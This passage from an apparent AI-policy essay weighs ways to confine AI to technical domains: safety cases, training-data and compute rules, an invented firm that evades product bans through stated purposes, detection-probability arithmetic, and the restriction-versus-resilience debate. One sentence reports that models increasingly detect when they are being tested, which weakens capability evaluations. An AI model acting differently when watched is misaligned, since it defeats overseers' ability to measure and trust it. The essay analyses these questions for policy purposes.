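Aguirre would have developers claim most safe harbors with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains the method: the developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that people can test. For the claim that a system is technical, the smaller claims might be:

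1. Training started from random weights or from another approved model.
2. All the training data came from approved sources.
3. The model in use has the weights which that training produced.
4. Testers could not get the model to predict or persuade people well, even after fine-tuning it.

Inspectors could check the first three against training records. One day they might also use what Aguirre calls attested training, in which chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. The fourth is harder to check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion that safety cases could, in the short term, rely on tests to show that a system lacks an ability. But Scher considers it infeasible at present to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

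A law could therefore grant the safe harbor on evidence about training and use the tests only to disqualify systems. Scher's suggestion for preventing AI that can do AI research similarly pairs the 5 percent limit on code in the training data with a maximum score on tests of AI research. For human writing, an absolute limit would be safer than a percentage, because 5 percent of a 10-trillion-token dataset is 500 billion tokens, almost five times as much text as Galactica's whole dataset.

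Someone also has to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent when nobody understands them. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests of these abilities for an imaginary robotics company choosing an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

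Barrett and colleagues would also require developers to list the simplifications in their argument and show that each is true enough for the decision. One such simplification, "Scientific papers contain nothing about people," is false, and nobody yet knows whether it is close enough to the truth for this purpose. A safe harbor could therefore provide some confidence about what a model learned from, but it would leave open how much the model had learned about people.

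### An invented engineering assistant

Suppose a company called Northmoor trains a general-purpose model with 200 billion parameters on internet text, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It fine-tunes the model on engineering manuals, names it Northmoor Engineer and sells it to 400 businesses under a contract that forbids non-engineering uses. Northmoor's own staff use the model to plan negotiations and prepare arguments for legislators.

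| Lever | The product sold to businesses | The same model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Product ban | Passes a stated-purpose test, but fails a strict inability test | Not covered if the ban applies only to products on offer |
| License | Needs none if the law excludes tools for work | Not covered |
| Data rule | Violates it | Violates it |
| Computing-power rule | Records show the size of the training run but not the subject | Same |
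| Purchasing rule | Loses government sales if the agency insists on training records | Not covered |

Only the data rule forbids the model in both settings, but most of the evidence is in Northmoor's own files. The company could hand over the engineering manuals and claim it started from random weights.

A legislature might combine the product ban, the license and the purchasing rule, and define technical systems by stated purpose in all three. Northmoor would then satisfy all three agencies with the same brochure and contract, and the in-house use would continue unnoticed.

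Combining the data rule with a register of large training runs would work much better. If the manuals contain 20 billion tokens, training on them would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The cloud company's records show more than a thousand times that much compute, so Northmoor has to explain what the rest was for. It could claim to have trained on 25 trillion tokens of simulated physics, but inspectors could then ask for the data and repeat parts of the training to check what the model was trained on. Both rules apply from the start of training, so Northmoor could not escape them by keeping the model in-house.

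This combination would still miss some violations. Northmoor could use a few of its own chips to fine-tune a permitted model on conversations, or train a model in its own data center and understate the size of the run.

The two published packages would treat Northmoor differently. Under Aguirre's package, Northmoor would have to register the training run, but it might then qualify for the compute safe harbor without showing that the model was narrow. The draft agreement would forbid a new run of that size. If Northmoor had trained the model before the agreement took effect, it could probably keep selling the model and using it in-house.

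### Independent checks

Using several levers also gives a regulator more chances to detect a violation. If three checks are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of detecting it, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit of cloud records has a 30 percent chance of exposing Northmoor, its employees have a 40 percent chance of reporting it, and test purchases have a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 66 percent.

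The formula fails if the checks can all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose that three agencies have the same individual chances of 30, 40 and 20 percent, but all rely on Northmoor's description of its model. There is a 50 percent chance that the description is good enough to fool all of them. If it is not, they detect the violation independently, with probabilities of 60, 80 and 40 percent. The combined probability is then

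0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6)

or about 48 percent. Adding more agencies that read the same description could never raise it above 50 percent. For the in-house use in the earlier example, which was worth $200 million, the fine needed to deter the firm would rise from about $300 million to about $420 million.

Many of the methods in Scher's catalog depend on what a company declares, such as signed statements from employees and advance registration of research plans. Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and sting operations depend much less on these declarations. In a sting, an official might pose as a customer trying to buy a forbidden companion chatbot. Declarations are still useful because other evidence can contradict them. Scher notes that registration makes it harder for a company to claim that it broke a rule by accident.

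Checks that look independent may share a weakness. A cloud company that copies the customer's stated purpose into its records adds no new evidence of that purpose. Employees may also believe that stated purpose and see nothing to report.

False alarms also add up. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant firms, about 14 percent of them will be flagged at least once. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

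### The case for resilience

Some researchers would put much less effort into restricting AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

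Kapoor and colleagues criticize both those who rely mainly on slowing improvements in AI and those who try to protect existing institutions from it. They grant that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they think it impedes progress when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. A technical-domain mandate would ban all AI legal advice, along with most other ways of using AI to help people directly.

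They also discuss medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and ask how to make testing faster. A mandate would allow AI that designs a drug, and probably AI that simulates its effects, but would forbid AI that explains a trial to patients or answers their questions at night. It could therefore speed up discovery, which is already fast, without shortening the trials.

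Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a mandate would bind law-abiding companies while other people kept using general-purpose models they had already downloaded. They favor reforming institutions and using many defenses at once, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense. For example, a bank might protect a customer from manipulative AI by delaying an unusual transfer until the customer has spoken to a relative.

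Scher and colleagues had already answered the general argument for adapting to AI instead of halting it. They support better defenses but expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to make attack much cheaper than defense. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. Superintelligent AI might also invent new methods of psychological manipulation.

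In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, which is not a reply to Kapoor and colleagues, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently, and that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones. This could justify slowing AI down. But they also say that institutions absorb these shocks, which is a reason to repair institutions, as Kapoor and colleagues propose.

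The restrictionists' reply is more persuasive for a halt to superintelligence than for a technical-domain mandate. A mandate would permit AI for biology, so it would do little about biological weapons. It is better suited to preventing new kinds of manipulation, but how persuasive the reply is there depends on whether people would notice the manipulation in time to build defenses.

It also depends on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, so it is consistent with such a gap. A lasting gap would give institutions more time to adapt, but defenses that take years to build may come too late if it closes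 quickly.
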